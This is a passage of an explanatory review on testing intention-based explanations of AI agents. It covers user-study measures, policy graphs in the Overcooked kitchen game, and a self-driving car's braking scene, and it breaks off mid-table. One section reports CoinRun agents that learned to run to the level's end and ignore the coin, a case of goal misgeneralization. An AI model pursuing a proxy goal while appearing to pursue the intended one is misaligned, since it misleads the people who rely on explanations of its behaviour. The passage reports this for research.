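# Testing intention-based explanations on people: what user studies would need to show

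## What intention-based explanations are and what can be measured about them

An intention-based explanation explains an artificial agent's action by naming the goal the action served. An agent is a program or robot that acts in an environment over time, such as a self-driving car, a household robot or a character in a game. Some researchers call these explanations teleological or telic. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of automated systems understandable to people. Designers hope these explanations will help recipients understand, predict or work with the agent better.

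In the cooking game Overcooked, two agents share a kitchen and have to deliver as much onion soup as they can before time runs out. They put three onions in a pot and let the soup cook, then one of them fetches a dish, fills it and carries it to the service area. Suppose an agent picks up an onion. One explanation lists the conditions when it acted: its hands were empty, an onion lay in front of it and the pot had room. Another explanation is that it picked up the onion to put it in the pot and make soup, which was its goal. Both may be true. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), who use this example in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, trace the difference to two senses of "why", "what caused this?" and "what was this for?" They observe that most earlier work on agents of this kind answered only the first question.

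There is reason to think that the goal is more useful to a recipient than the conditions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of social science research on explanation, describes what the psychologist Fritz Heider called equifinality, which means that someone who fails to reach a goal one way will try another. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or knocks it down, whereas iron filings separated from a magnet by a wall stay where they are. If the kitchen agent really pursues soup, a recipient who knows this can work out what it will do when the nearest pot is full, which the list of conditions does not cover. If the agent has only acquired a habit of picking up onions, a recipient who believes it is pursuing soup will predict wrongly, and perhaps with more confidence than before.

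### Beliefs, desires and the reasons people give

A goal rarely explains an action by itself. A desire is a state of affairs that the agent wants, a belief is what it takes to be true, and an intention is the commitment to act that results from both. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, illustrate this practical reasoning with a person who wants to get in better shape, believes that running leads to that, and therefore intends to run. In the same way, the kitchen agent wants soup, believes that the pot has room, and intends to put an onion in. An explanation of an action can cite either the belief or the desire. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, give the example of a boy who opens a window because he believes that someone is outside, or because he wants to see who it is.

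The psychologist Bertram Malle adds valuings to these, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) uses valuings to explain choices between several routes to one goal. For example, a preference for good coffee explains why an agent walked to a shop when there was a coffee machine in the kitchen nearby. The desire for coffee alone does not explain this, because the machine would also have satisfied it.

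Winikoff and colleagues work with BDI agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly programmed into them, so an explanation can draw on these directly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) defines an explanation as a set of factors, each a desire, a belief or a valuing. An agent that learned its game by trial and error has no explicitly programmed goals, so anyone explaining it has to infer them from what it does. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do this by counting which actions the agent takes in which situations.

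The expectation that people want to hear about goals rests largely on Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour. In this theory, people first sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional. Malle and colleagues compare two statements about a student, Anne: she studied all night because she wanted to do well, and she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. The "because" clause is the same in both, but in the first it gives a reason Anne acted on, while in the second it gives a cause that affected her without her choosing.

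The theory distinguishes three modes of explanation for intentional behaviour. Reasons are the beliefs, desires and valuings on which someone based a decision to act. The person must have been aware of them, so it makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint if she didn't know he had helped. A causal history of reasons explains where the reasons came from. "Kim did not vote because she is lazy" is an example, since Kim did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shall not vote". Enabling factors explain how the action succeeded. In the onion example, the agent wants soup (a reason), its training rewarded it for delivering soup (causal history), and the onion was within reach (an enabling factor). An intention-based explanation is a reason explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report from Malle's work that reasons make up about three in four of the explanations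 people give for intentional acts.

There is also evidence that people explain machines in the same way. Winikoff and colleagues cite experiments in which people explained robots' behaviour by beliefs and desires. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior*, found that perceived purpose best predicted how highly participants rated an explanation, whether a person or a computer was driving the car. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, concludes that researchers can adapt the framework for human action to artificial agents.

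Malle's theory describes the explanations that people give, however, and doesn't establish which explanations help them. The explanations people give also depend on whose behaviour they are explaining. In the first of six studies by Malle and colleagues, 139 students recalled occasions on which they had tried to explain their own behaviour or someone else's. They gave on average 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories for their own intentional acts, but 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories for other people's. Causal histories were unusually common in that study, and in four of the other five, observers gave more reasons than causal histories. But the difference between how people explained themselves and how they explained others recurred. Observers also repeatedly leaned towards desires, while people explaining themselves leaned towards beliefs. Malle and colleagues suggest that other people's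 desires are easier to infer because they follow from general social rules and show in movement, whereas beliefs are particular to the person.

An observer of an artificial agent may well have guessed its goal already. Anyone who knows Overcooked, for example, can see what the onion is for. But the observer may not know what the agent believes, for instance that the left-hand pot is empty. The theory is therefore good evidence that recipients will find talk of goals natural, but weaker evidence that they will learn anything from it.

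### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also sound natural and be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the system's output. The paper gives the example of a system with an extra component that writes explanations and was trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing about this setup makes them faithful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose AI models, still covers the evaluation of plausibility and faithfulness under separate headings.

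A reader's approval of an explanation is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matched the system's inner workings would already understand the system and would not need the explanation. A reader who approves of "it took the onion to make soup" is comparing the sentence with what a sensible cook would do. If the agent had been rewarded in training only for carrying things, it might have made the same movement, and the reader would have approved of the explanation even though it was wrong. Someone who had watched the agent for hours might notice the error from its behaviour, but a high rating on a questionnaire does not show whether the reader had any such evidence.

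An explanation that helps users perform better is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its decisions by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon find the sensible-looking explanations more convincing, accept the right decisions and do better at their task, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system decided. A faithful explanation can also fail to help users. As Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note, a complete breakdown of a complex model's code would be the most reliable explanation of it, but most recipients could do nothing with it. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately, by intervening on the system and without relying on readers' opinions.

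### Seven measures

Usefulness here means a measured gain in what recipients can predict, decide or do because of an explanation. User studies often measure something else. The table lists seven measures, each with a question a researcher might ask someone who has just read an explanation of the kitchen agent.

| Measure | Sample question or task | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two explanations do you prefer? | Self-report |
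| Rated satisfaction | How satisfying is this explanation, from 1 to 7? | Self-report |
| Trust | How far would you trust this agent to run the kitchen, from 1 to 7? | Self-report |
| Felt understanding | How well do you understand why the agent acts as it does, from 1 to 7? | Self-report |
| Prediction test | Both pots are now full. What will the agent do next? | Right answer: what the agent does |
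| Task performance | Play alongside the agent for three minutes. | Objective score: soups delivered |
| Appropriate reliance | The agent proposes to fetch a dish. Do you accept or overrule it? | Right answer: whether the proposal was good |

The first four rows record what participants think. Winikoff and colleagues measured preference when they asked people to rank five explanations of an agent's behaviour. Preference, unlike satisfaction, is comparative, so the explanation ranked first may still be poor. Self-reports are the right evidence if the aim is to leave people satisfied with an explanation. They are indirect evidence of anything else, because no fact about the agent can make them wrong.

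A prediction test scores participants' answers against what the agent actually does. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this forward simulation. Participants receive an explanation and an input, and predict the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. The last condition matters for intention-based explanations because it separates knowledge of this agent from general knowledge of cooking. If the kitchen agent plays badly, a participant who names the sensible move gets the answer wrong. The situation also has to be new, because otherwise participants could answer from memory. In a related test, participants say what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

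How well people feel they understand a system may not match how well they can predict it. Hase and Bansal studied how explanations affect this ability to predict. Sado and colleagues report that the explanations users considered good in that study were not necessarily the ones that helped them.

Trust and appropriate reliance are also easy to confuse. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 70 are good. Without explanations, a participant accepts 50 of the good proposals and 10 of the bad, which makes 70 correct decisions (50 good proposals accepted and 20 bad ones rejected). Persuasive explanations lead the participant to accept everything, so trust rises but the number of correct decisions is still 70. Other explanations lead the participant to accept 65 good proposals and 5 bad ones, which makes 90 correct decisions with fewer acceptances than under the persuasive explanations.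 Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar purpose for explanations when a system assists a human decision-maker, which is to give the user a better sense of whether a particular decision is likely to be correct.

Of the seven measures, task performance is the closest to what an employer or a passenger cares about, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A team may deliver more soup because the human partner understood the agent or was quick with the controls.

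### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. At the most demanding level, real users carry out the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses using explanations meant for them, and students take an exam after using a system that gives homework hints. They also add a baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task.

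At the middle level, participants who need not be experts work on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. This costs less and allows more participants. At the last level, researchers use no participants and score explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this where a method is still immature, where experiments on people would be unethical, or where earlier experiments have already shown that the proxy tracks something people benefit from. Without such earlier experiments, the score describes the explanation but gives no evidence of whether it helps the recipient.

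A study's level does not determine which of the seven measures it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples for the middle level include a forced choice between two explanations, which yields a preference, and forward simulation, which has a right answer. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that researchers "evaluated the method with users" unless they also know what the users had to do.

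### The argument for user studies

The case for putting intention-based explanations in front of people comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. Usefulness is a relation between an explanation and its recipient.
2. Nobody can read a recipient's reactions off the text of the explanation, or off the designer's intuition.
3. Researchers therefore have to observe those reactions.

It is hard to dispute that the value of an explanation depends on who receives it. Someone who has never seen the game may learn something from "to make soup", but a regular player learns nothing from it. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect the need for explanation to vary with the user's expertise and the time available, and Montese treats explanation as a conversation, which has to suit the listener.

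The second premise is an empirical claim and could be false. In its favour, Miller argues that the experts who best understand a system are badly placed to judge what will be useful to lay people, and that most researchers in the field have still relied on their own intuitions. But Miller's remedy is to build on psychology, and a designer who had read Malle might be able to forecast well enough how recipients will respond to an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues found that perceived purpose is associated with high ratings, which gives this possibility some support, at least for ratings, although participants rather than designers judged how much purpose each explanation conveyed. For prediction, the result that Sado and colleagues report from Hase and Bansal is evidence against it.

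The premise may well hold for some of the seven measures and fail for others. It would fail for prediction if people regularly predicted best after receiving the explanations that designers or psychological theory favour. Experiments with cars, household robots, game-playing agents and language models test this.

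## Policy graphs: scoring explanations without human participants

The onion explanation comes from a method that its designers scored without human participants. It is a good first case because the method defines exactly when an agent has an intention, so anyone can check what the scores measure.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues designed the method for opaque agents, where the person who wants an explanation has no access to the agent's program, training or rewards and can only watch what it does. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) is a later, shorter account with further examples. Both start from a policy graph, a model of an agent built by counting which actions it takes in which simplified states, and what follows.

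### From observations to intentions

An observer first records the agent at work. For Overcooked, the researchers recorded 1,500 games of up to 400 steps each. The recordings contain too many distinct situations to count, so the observer reduces each situation to a few predicates, statements that are either true or false. The kitchen predicates cover what the agent is holding, how full each pot is, and which move would take the agent towards the onions, the dishes, a pot or the service area. Richer versions add what the partner is holding and where it stands. Two moments in which the same predicates are true count as the same state.

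Counting then gives three probabilities: the share of time the agent spends in each state, P(s); how often it takes each action there, P(a|s); and how often that action leads to each possible next state, P(s'|a,s). If the agent was in some state 200 times and moved left on 150 of them, the probability of moving left there is 0.75. Anyone can check these numbers against the recorded games. In the graph, the states are points, and the arrows between them are labeled with these probabilities. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, so the probability of a whole sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of each step.

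The graph doesn't contain goals yet, so a person has to propose them as hypotheses about what the agent is trying to do. Each proposed goal, called a desire d, has two parts, a state region S_d and an action a_d. For "deliver soup", S_d contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the service area, and a_d is "interact", the command agents use to pick things up, put them down and hand them over. The researchers proposed three kinds of desire: delivering soup, putting the first onion in an empty pot, and adding an onion to a pot that already held one or two. Training had rewarded the agents only for delivering soup.

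The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that the agent will fulfil desire d, starting from state s:

I_d(s) = the sum, over all paths from s to a state in S_d, of P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

An agent can walk in circles, so there may be infinitely many paths. The algorithm therefore works backwards from S_d. It first gives each state in S_d the probability that the agent performs a_d there. It then passes this value back to every state that leads to that one, multiplied by the probability of making that step, and repeats this until the amounts become negligible. It doesn't pass values back through a step that already fulfils the desire, because the result would then be the expected number of soups delivered, which can exceed 1.

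Suppose the desire is to put an onion in the pot. In state A, the agent holds an onion and stands one step from the pot. It steps up to the pot (state B) with probability 0.6 and otherwise moves to state X, from which it never returns. In B, it puts the onion in the pot with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to X. The intention value is therefore 0.9 in B, 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in A, and 0 in X.

### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

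The method attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least the commitment threshold, C. With C = 0.5, the agent in the example intends to fill the pot in both A and B, but with C = 0.6 it has this intention only in B.

The answer to "What do you intend to do?" lists every desire whose intention value reaches the threshold in the current state, along with that value. The answer to "How do you plan to do it?" is a route to fulfilling the desire. The simpler algorithm always moves to the reachable state with the highest intention value until the desire is fulfilled, so its answer is optimistic. A second algorithm samples possible futures at random and records which succeed and which fall below the threshold on the way.

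To answer "Why did you do that?", the method checks whether the action raised an intention value. In A, stepping up to the pot raises the value from 0.54 to 0.9, so the explanation is that the agent stepped up to fill the pot. Wandering off lowers it from 0.54 to 0, so filling the pot cannot explain that action. Some actions, such as buying a lottery ticket, lower the chance of success on average but sometimes raise it. For these, the method reports the probability and size of an increase. If no attributed desire passes either test, the method treats the action as unintentional.

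Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example from a real policy graph. An agent holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, with its partner to the southwest. With C = 0.5, the answer to "what" is that the agent intends to deliver soup, with a value of 0.505. It would interact with the pot because this raises the value by 0.08. To deliver the soup, it would interact, go right, go down and interact again. The full answer also lists the predicates that change at each step. The value is low because the partner may be about to fetch a dish of its own. The partner often gets stuck holding a dish when there is no soup left to collect, and the agent leaves the delivery to the partner 49.5% of the time. Someone told only that the agent intends to deliver soup would therefore be wrong about what it does roughly half the time.

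The increase in a "why" answer measures how much the action changes an observer's expectation of success, and a fully predictable action changes it very little. Suppose the agent in the example always stepped from A to B. The intention value in A would then be 0.9, the same as in B, so stepping up to the pot would not raise it, although the agent could not fill the pot without that step. A recipient could also easily take a small increase to mean that the action hardly mattered.

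### The two scores

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues summarise a policy graph with two numbers. The attributed intention probability, which they call interpretability, is the share of time the agent spends in states where some intention reaches the threshold. The expected intention, which they call reliability, is the average intention value in those states, weighted by the time the agent spends in each.

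Suppose the agent in the example spends 30% of its time in A, 18% in B and 52% in X. With C = 0.5, A and B both count, so the method attributes an intention 48% of the time. The average value across A and B is (0.30 × 0.54 + 0.18 × 0.9) / 0.48 = 0.675. With C = 0.6, only B counts. The table also shows the share of the agent's total time in which an attributed intention is later fulfilled, and the share in which it is not.

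| | C = 0.5 | C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| States with an attributed intention | A and B | B |
| Interpretability score | 48% | 18% |
| Reliability score | 67.5% | 90% |
| Intention attributed and fulfilled | 32.4% of the time | 16.2% of the time |
| Intention attributed but not fulfilled | 15.6% of the time | 1.8% of the time |
| No intention attributed | 52% of the time | 82% of the time |

Raising the threshold C makes explanations more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. The reliability score can't fall below C, because it averages only values that are at least C. A score of 60% at C = 0.5 is therefore only 10 percentage points above the minimum.

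### What the agents in Overcooked scored

The researchers compared several agents in several kitchens. One pair had learned to play together by trial and error. In another pair, one agent imitated recorded human play and the other had learned to work with it. The baseline agent chose its actions at random. The Simple kitchen is a cramped room with one pot. In the Random 0 kitchen, a counter separates the two agents. One can reach the onions and dishes, and the other can reach the pots and the service area, so the first has to pass things across.

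The best result came from one of the trial-and-error agents in Random 0. At C = 0.5, it had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% certainty. In Simple, the agents divided the work, and those that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time because they appeared idle for most of the game. The agents on the onion side of Random 0 scored nothing because they could not reach a pot or the service area, and so could not fulfil any of the proposed desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires they could fulfil, such as placing an onion on the counter.

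The random agent also had a high reliability score, because in a few states, which made up less than 0.1% of its time, random actions were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. Its interpretability score, which is close to zero, shows this. But in those states the method would still explain the agent's random actions by a goal.

This can happen because the intention value measures how likely an outcome is, regardless of why. Montese acknowledges that the definition mixes how much an agent is drawn to a goal with how easy the goal is to reach. In the example, the agent steps up to the pot with probability 0.6 because it often chooses to go elsewhere. If it always tried to reach the pot but slipped 40% of the time, the value in A would still be 0.54. Montese proposes comparing this value with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to further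 the goal. The potential intention would be 1 for the wandering agent and 0.6 for the slipping one, so the slipping agent comes much closer to its maximum. The ordinary value is the same for both agents, and so are the two scores that depend on it.

The reliability score is also calculated from the policy graph, so any mistakes in the graph affect the score. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built imitation agents that acted on the probabilities in each graph, and compared their results with those of the original agents. In Random 0, the agent trained to work with the human imitator earned about 108 points per game with its partner. Imitations based on the two simplest sets of predicates earned none, while those based on the two richer sets did at least as well as the original. Yet the two intention scores differed little between the four sets. A graph can therefore leave out what makes an agent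 successful and still score about the same as one that includes it.

### Interpretability without a reader

The names of the scores go back to the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims for cooperative conversation. A speaker should say what is true (quality), say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use the maxims as criteria for explanations and concentrate on quality, which they link to reliability, and manner, which they link to interpretability.

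They define interpretability as whether the receiver can comprehend an explanation or use it correctly, which they say depends on the receiver. But the formula for the interpretability score has no term for the receiver. It adds up the time the agent spends in states where an intention value reaches C, so it measures how often an explanation is available, and "availability" would be a more accurate name.

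Availability matters because nobody can learn from an explanation that the method doesn't produce. But it can change while a reader's understanding stays the same. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that adding desires to the list raises the score. In Random 0, by contrast, the agent that had learned to work with the human imitator spent 80% of its time waiting for onions. This lowers its score, although someone watching would easily understand that it was standing still because it had no onions.

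An explanation can score well on both measures and still be useless to a reader. As an extreme case, suppose someone proposes the desire "to step left", which the agent can fulfil in any state. Almost any agent that keeps moving will step left eventually, so the intention value is close to 1 everywhere and both scores come out near 100%, even for the random agent. The resulting explanation would be "it picked up the onion in order to step left at some point". Nobody would seriously propose this desire, because people have a sense of which goals are worth mentioning. Neither score measures this kind of relevance, which Grice's maxim of relation covers.

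Three of the maxims can't be checked without knowing the listener, because whether an explanation is long enough, relevant or clear depends on who receives it. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply the same four maxims to a program that schedules hospital nurses. They hold that the recipient must ultimately decide whether an explanation is sufficient, and they surveyed people about the explanations their program generated.

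### Are explanations understood by construction?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reply that in their workflow the recipient proposes the desires and chooses predicates he or she can understand. They argue that people understand goals they have thought of themselves, so the recipient will understand an explanation that ends in one of these goals, and no experiment is needed to show it.

This has some merit. Someone who has defined "deliver soup" knows what the phrase means, whereas if a program found the desires automatically, the recipient would have to work out why anyone would want them. The proposer can also learn from the method whether their guess was right. A person who expected both agents in Simple to do a bit of everything would discover that one mostly cooks and the other mostly delivers. The researchers also learned from it. When the method found no intention for about 80 steps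 of a game in Random 0, they investigated and saw that the agent was waiting for a dish its partner had failed to pass over the counter.

The reply depends, however, on the proposer and the recipient being the same person. In Overcooked, the researchers proposed the desires, acting as potential recipients. They knew the game well enough to distinguish starting a pot from topping it up, which matters because one pot can cook while the agents fill another. A newcomer might not see why these are two goals. Most recipients will be in the newcomer's position, since few passengers or customers will write formal conditions for a state region. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that the predicates are a code between the recipient and the model, and that the result will hardly be interpretable if they don't share it. Observations of the agent can't show whether a given recipient shares the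 code, because that is a fact about the recipient.

Even people who helped to design an explanation may overestimate how well they understand it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, cite earlier work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped to design. In their own search, Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) had tested their methods with people. The search relied on words in titles and abstracts and will have missed some studies, but even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. One reason they found for not testing was the claim that a method was explainable by design.

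The reply has a second weakness, which remains even when the recipient proposed the goal, because the recipient has to understand more than the goal. In the 2024 paper, one "why" answer is that interacting furthers the desire to deliver soup because it has a "0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01". Here 0.99 is the probability that the action will make delivery more likely, and 0.01 is the expected increase in the probability of delivery. A reader could easily mistake 0.99 for the probability of delivery itself, which is 0.82. Knowing what "deliver soup" means doesn't help the reader interpret these numbers. The "how" answers are also demanding, since each step comes with a list of predicates that become true or false.

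There is evidence that people can misunderstand conditions that look readable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of logical conditions on a team's movements guaranteed that it would win a game of capture the flag. Each question had three possible answers, and participants chose the right one 45% of the time on average. Participants saw the conditions at different times as formulas, indented English text or a decision tree, and the format made no detectable difference. They were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The conditions in this study governed whole sequences of moves, which makes them harder than "the agent is holding soup", so the 45% figure is weak evidence of how well people would read a policy graph. The study does show that people may not understand logic even when it is put into English, and that their confidence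 is a poor guide to whether they have understood it.

A recipient who proposed the goal had already guessed it, so they can learn only how often the guess holds and in which states it fails. A prediction test could show whether knowing this helps.

### Whose scepticism does the threshold represent?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe C as the recipient's scepticism, the lowest probability at which that person is willing to believe that the agent will try to fulfil a desire. They introduced it because people may vastly overestimate a low probability and so convince themselves of something false. This worry is reasonable, but they chose the value of C without consulting human readers. They used 0.5 for their main Overcooked results. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) used the same value for driving data in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, as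 a reasonable trade-off between the two scores.

Small changes in C can change the explanation even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. The agent with the dish in front of the finished soup had an intention value of 0.505, so it counts as intending to deliver soup at C = 0.5 but not at C = 0.51.

To help users choose C, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues plot one score against the other as C varies. The plot shows both scores at each setting, but not which setting is best for a recipient. In the worked example, lowering C from 0.6 to 0.5 provides explanations that come true for a further 16.2% of the time, and explanations that do not come true for a further 13.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much recipients gain from the explanations that come true and lose from those that don't.

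Suppose a recipient gains g from an explanation that comes true and loses h from one that doesn't. Attributing an intention in state s is then worthwhile on average if I_d(s) × g is greater than (1 − I_d(s)) × h, so the best threshold is C = h / (g + h). The threshold should be 0.5 if a wrong explanation does as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much.

The values of g and h depend on who reads the explanation and how they use it, so they can't be found by watching the agent. A human partner who reads that the agent is about to fill the left-hand pot, and so goes to the other one, loses time if the explanation is false, while an auditor who reads the same sentence in a report may lose nothing. For an experienced player who had already guessed the plan, g is zero. The values also depend on how people interpret the numbers. If they treat an intention value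 of 0.54 as near certainty, they will act on it too readily, and a higher threshold would protect them. If they interpret it correctly, they can apply their own threshold and hardly need C.

Recipients could set C themselves, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do want them to control the trade-off. This would be better than a default chosen by researchers, but it would show only which setting people prefer. To find out which setting helps them, researchers would have to give people explanations at different thresholds and measure how well those people predict or work with the agent.

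Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that human studies "may be needed" to fine-tune explanations to what people want, but leave them outside the scope of their work. Montese and colleagues plan to study how their explanations affect trust among non-experts. Trust would be a poor guide to C, since wrong explanations can also increase it. Explanations of this general kind can be tested with questions that have right answers. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) summarised the behaviour of teams of agents in diagrams that show which agents do which tasks, and in what order. They added written answers to questions about when, why not and what next. The diagrams contain no intentions. In two user studies, these summaries and answers significantly improved how accurately people answered questions about the agents. Overcooked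 itself has also been used in a study with human participants.

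## A braking car: why a test of faithfulness is a different test

Montese and colleagues applied policy graphs to a car in city traffic. Both scores were high, but in one scene the method attributed the car's braking to a goal that probably had little to do with it.

The recordings come from a public collection that *nuScenes* (2019) introduced. Two cars with identical sensors recorded its 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, in Boston and Singapore. Montese and colleagues used the 830 scenes that had suitable annotations and position data. They reduced each moment to eleven predicates, such as the car's speed, its position in the lane and whether a pedestrian, crosswalk or traffic light was ahead. They proposed nine safe desires, including keeping to a lane, changing lanes and braking for pedestrians, and four unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign.

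With C = 0.5, the car had an attributed intention 75.7% of the time and fulfilled it with 92.0% certainty. Much of this comes from lane keeping, which is easy to fulfil. When the car is moving forwards in its lane with no turn coming up, it only has to go straight, accelerate or brake.

The unsafe desires show that a high rate of fulfilment means little. The method occasionally attributed to the car an intention to ignore pedestrians at medium or high speed, and the car fulfilled it 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than it fulfilled the intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk (83.6%). The car regularly did not brake with people in front of it, but it may have had no need to. Montese and colleagues note that a pedestrian may be in another lane or may be a police officer directing traffic, so the figure is not evidence that the car had a goal of ignoring people.

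### Scene 1084

In scene 1084, the car joins a main road and starts moving to a lane further left. Just before it finishes, another vehicle cuts in from the far-left lane without signalling, and the car brakes almost to a halt. The other vehicle then pauses, and the car completes its lane change and drives on.

Montese and colleagues queried the policy graph when the car was nearly stationary. The answer to "What do you intend to do?" was a lane change to the right, with an intention value (the probability of fulfilling a desire from the current state) of 0.589. The answer to "Why would you brake?" was that braking furthers a lane change to the left, because it has a one in five chance of raising the intention value for that desire, and would raise it by only 0.008.

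Montese and colleagues suspect that the car braked to avoid an obstacle or as an emergency measure. Neither goal was on their list, so the method could not identify either one. It returned a very weak match instead.

They plan to add the missing desires. This would produce a better sentence, but the method might still give it for the wrong reasons. Suppose "avoid an obstacle" means braking when there is an object ahead. The predicate for objects covers moving vehicles as well as debris and traffic cones, so it would be true both when a vehicle cuts in and when the car follows another at a safe distance towards a red light. The method could then attribute many ordinary stops to obstacle avoidance.

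### Three different claims

Someone who says that the car braked in order to change lanes might be making any of three claims:

1. The car usually reaches this goal from this state.
2. This goal produced the braking.
3. A recipient is better off for hearing about it.

The reliability score is evidence that the car usually reaches the goal, but not that the goal explains why it acts. In scene 1084, the car later changed lanes to the left, so anyone who expected this would have been right, even though the lane change was probably not why it braked.

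An agent can reach a goal reliably without pursuing it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to get there. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Someone who watched the training and thought the agents were running right to get the coin would have correctly predicted that they would reach it, even though that explanation of their behaviour was wrong.

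The success rate after the move would not have answered the question either. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained this way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding hazards. Both rates are above 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5, a policy graph could attribute to both agents an intention to get the coin at the start of a typical level.

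### Changing the supposed cause

Researchers can test whether something produced an action by changing it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. A popular explanation was that trained agents aim at tunnels, gaps that let the ball through to the top of the wall. Heat maps of the screen areas that influenced an agent's decisions seemed to confirm this, because the area around the tunnel was bright. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the bright area did not reliably follow it. They also collected 46 of researchers' claims based on such heat maps and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

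The same approach works for statements about what would happen. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid some medical test results from a model that predicts dementia, and had language models write reports on its predictions, including whether a missing test would change them. He then restored the results to check those statements. They were right only 27% to 41% of the time until he added a step that checked them against the model.

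Researchers can also remove the inputs that an explanation cites, or keep those inputs and remove the rest. If the car braked because a vehicle cut in, it should not brake when that vehicle is absent. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines an object in a nuScenes scene as an active cause if the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different without it. Nobody can rerun a recorded drive without the object, so Chembu and colleagues had a language model judge the causes in each scene, and human reviewers had to edit 46% of the results.

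*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models, which, unlike recorded drives, can be run again with altered images. These models write a reason before they produce a path for the car. The researchers erased the object named in the reason from the camera images and ran each model again. The new reasons no longer cited the object, but the new paths did not always match the new reasons.

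Researchers can also check an explanation method by applying it to agents whose goals are already established. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a CoinRun agent that was trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level and then collected coins placed anywhere. A method fails this check if it attributes a desire for the coin to both this agent and the one that ignores coins.

### What these tests look like for an intention

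Researchers have to test for an intention by changing the situation in ways that matter to the goal, because they can't erase an intention from an image as they can an object. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that suggests how. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, if Alice wouldn't bother to water her plants were they certain to grow anyway, then she waters them to make them grow.

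The definition also separates goals from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still have lit the fire if her car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. A policy graph can't make this distinction, because it only records what tends to follow an action. For instance, braking slows the traffic behind, and if someone had proposed slowing that traffic as a desire, the method could have given it as the reason for braking.

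The table applies the idea to scene 1084, showing what the car should do under each of two explanations if researchers could rerun the scene in a simulator.

| Change | If it brakes to change lanes to the left | If it brakes to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
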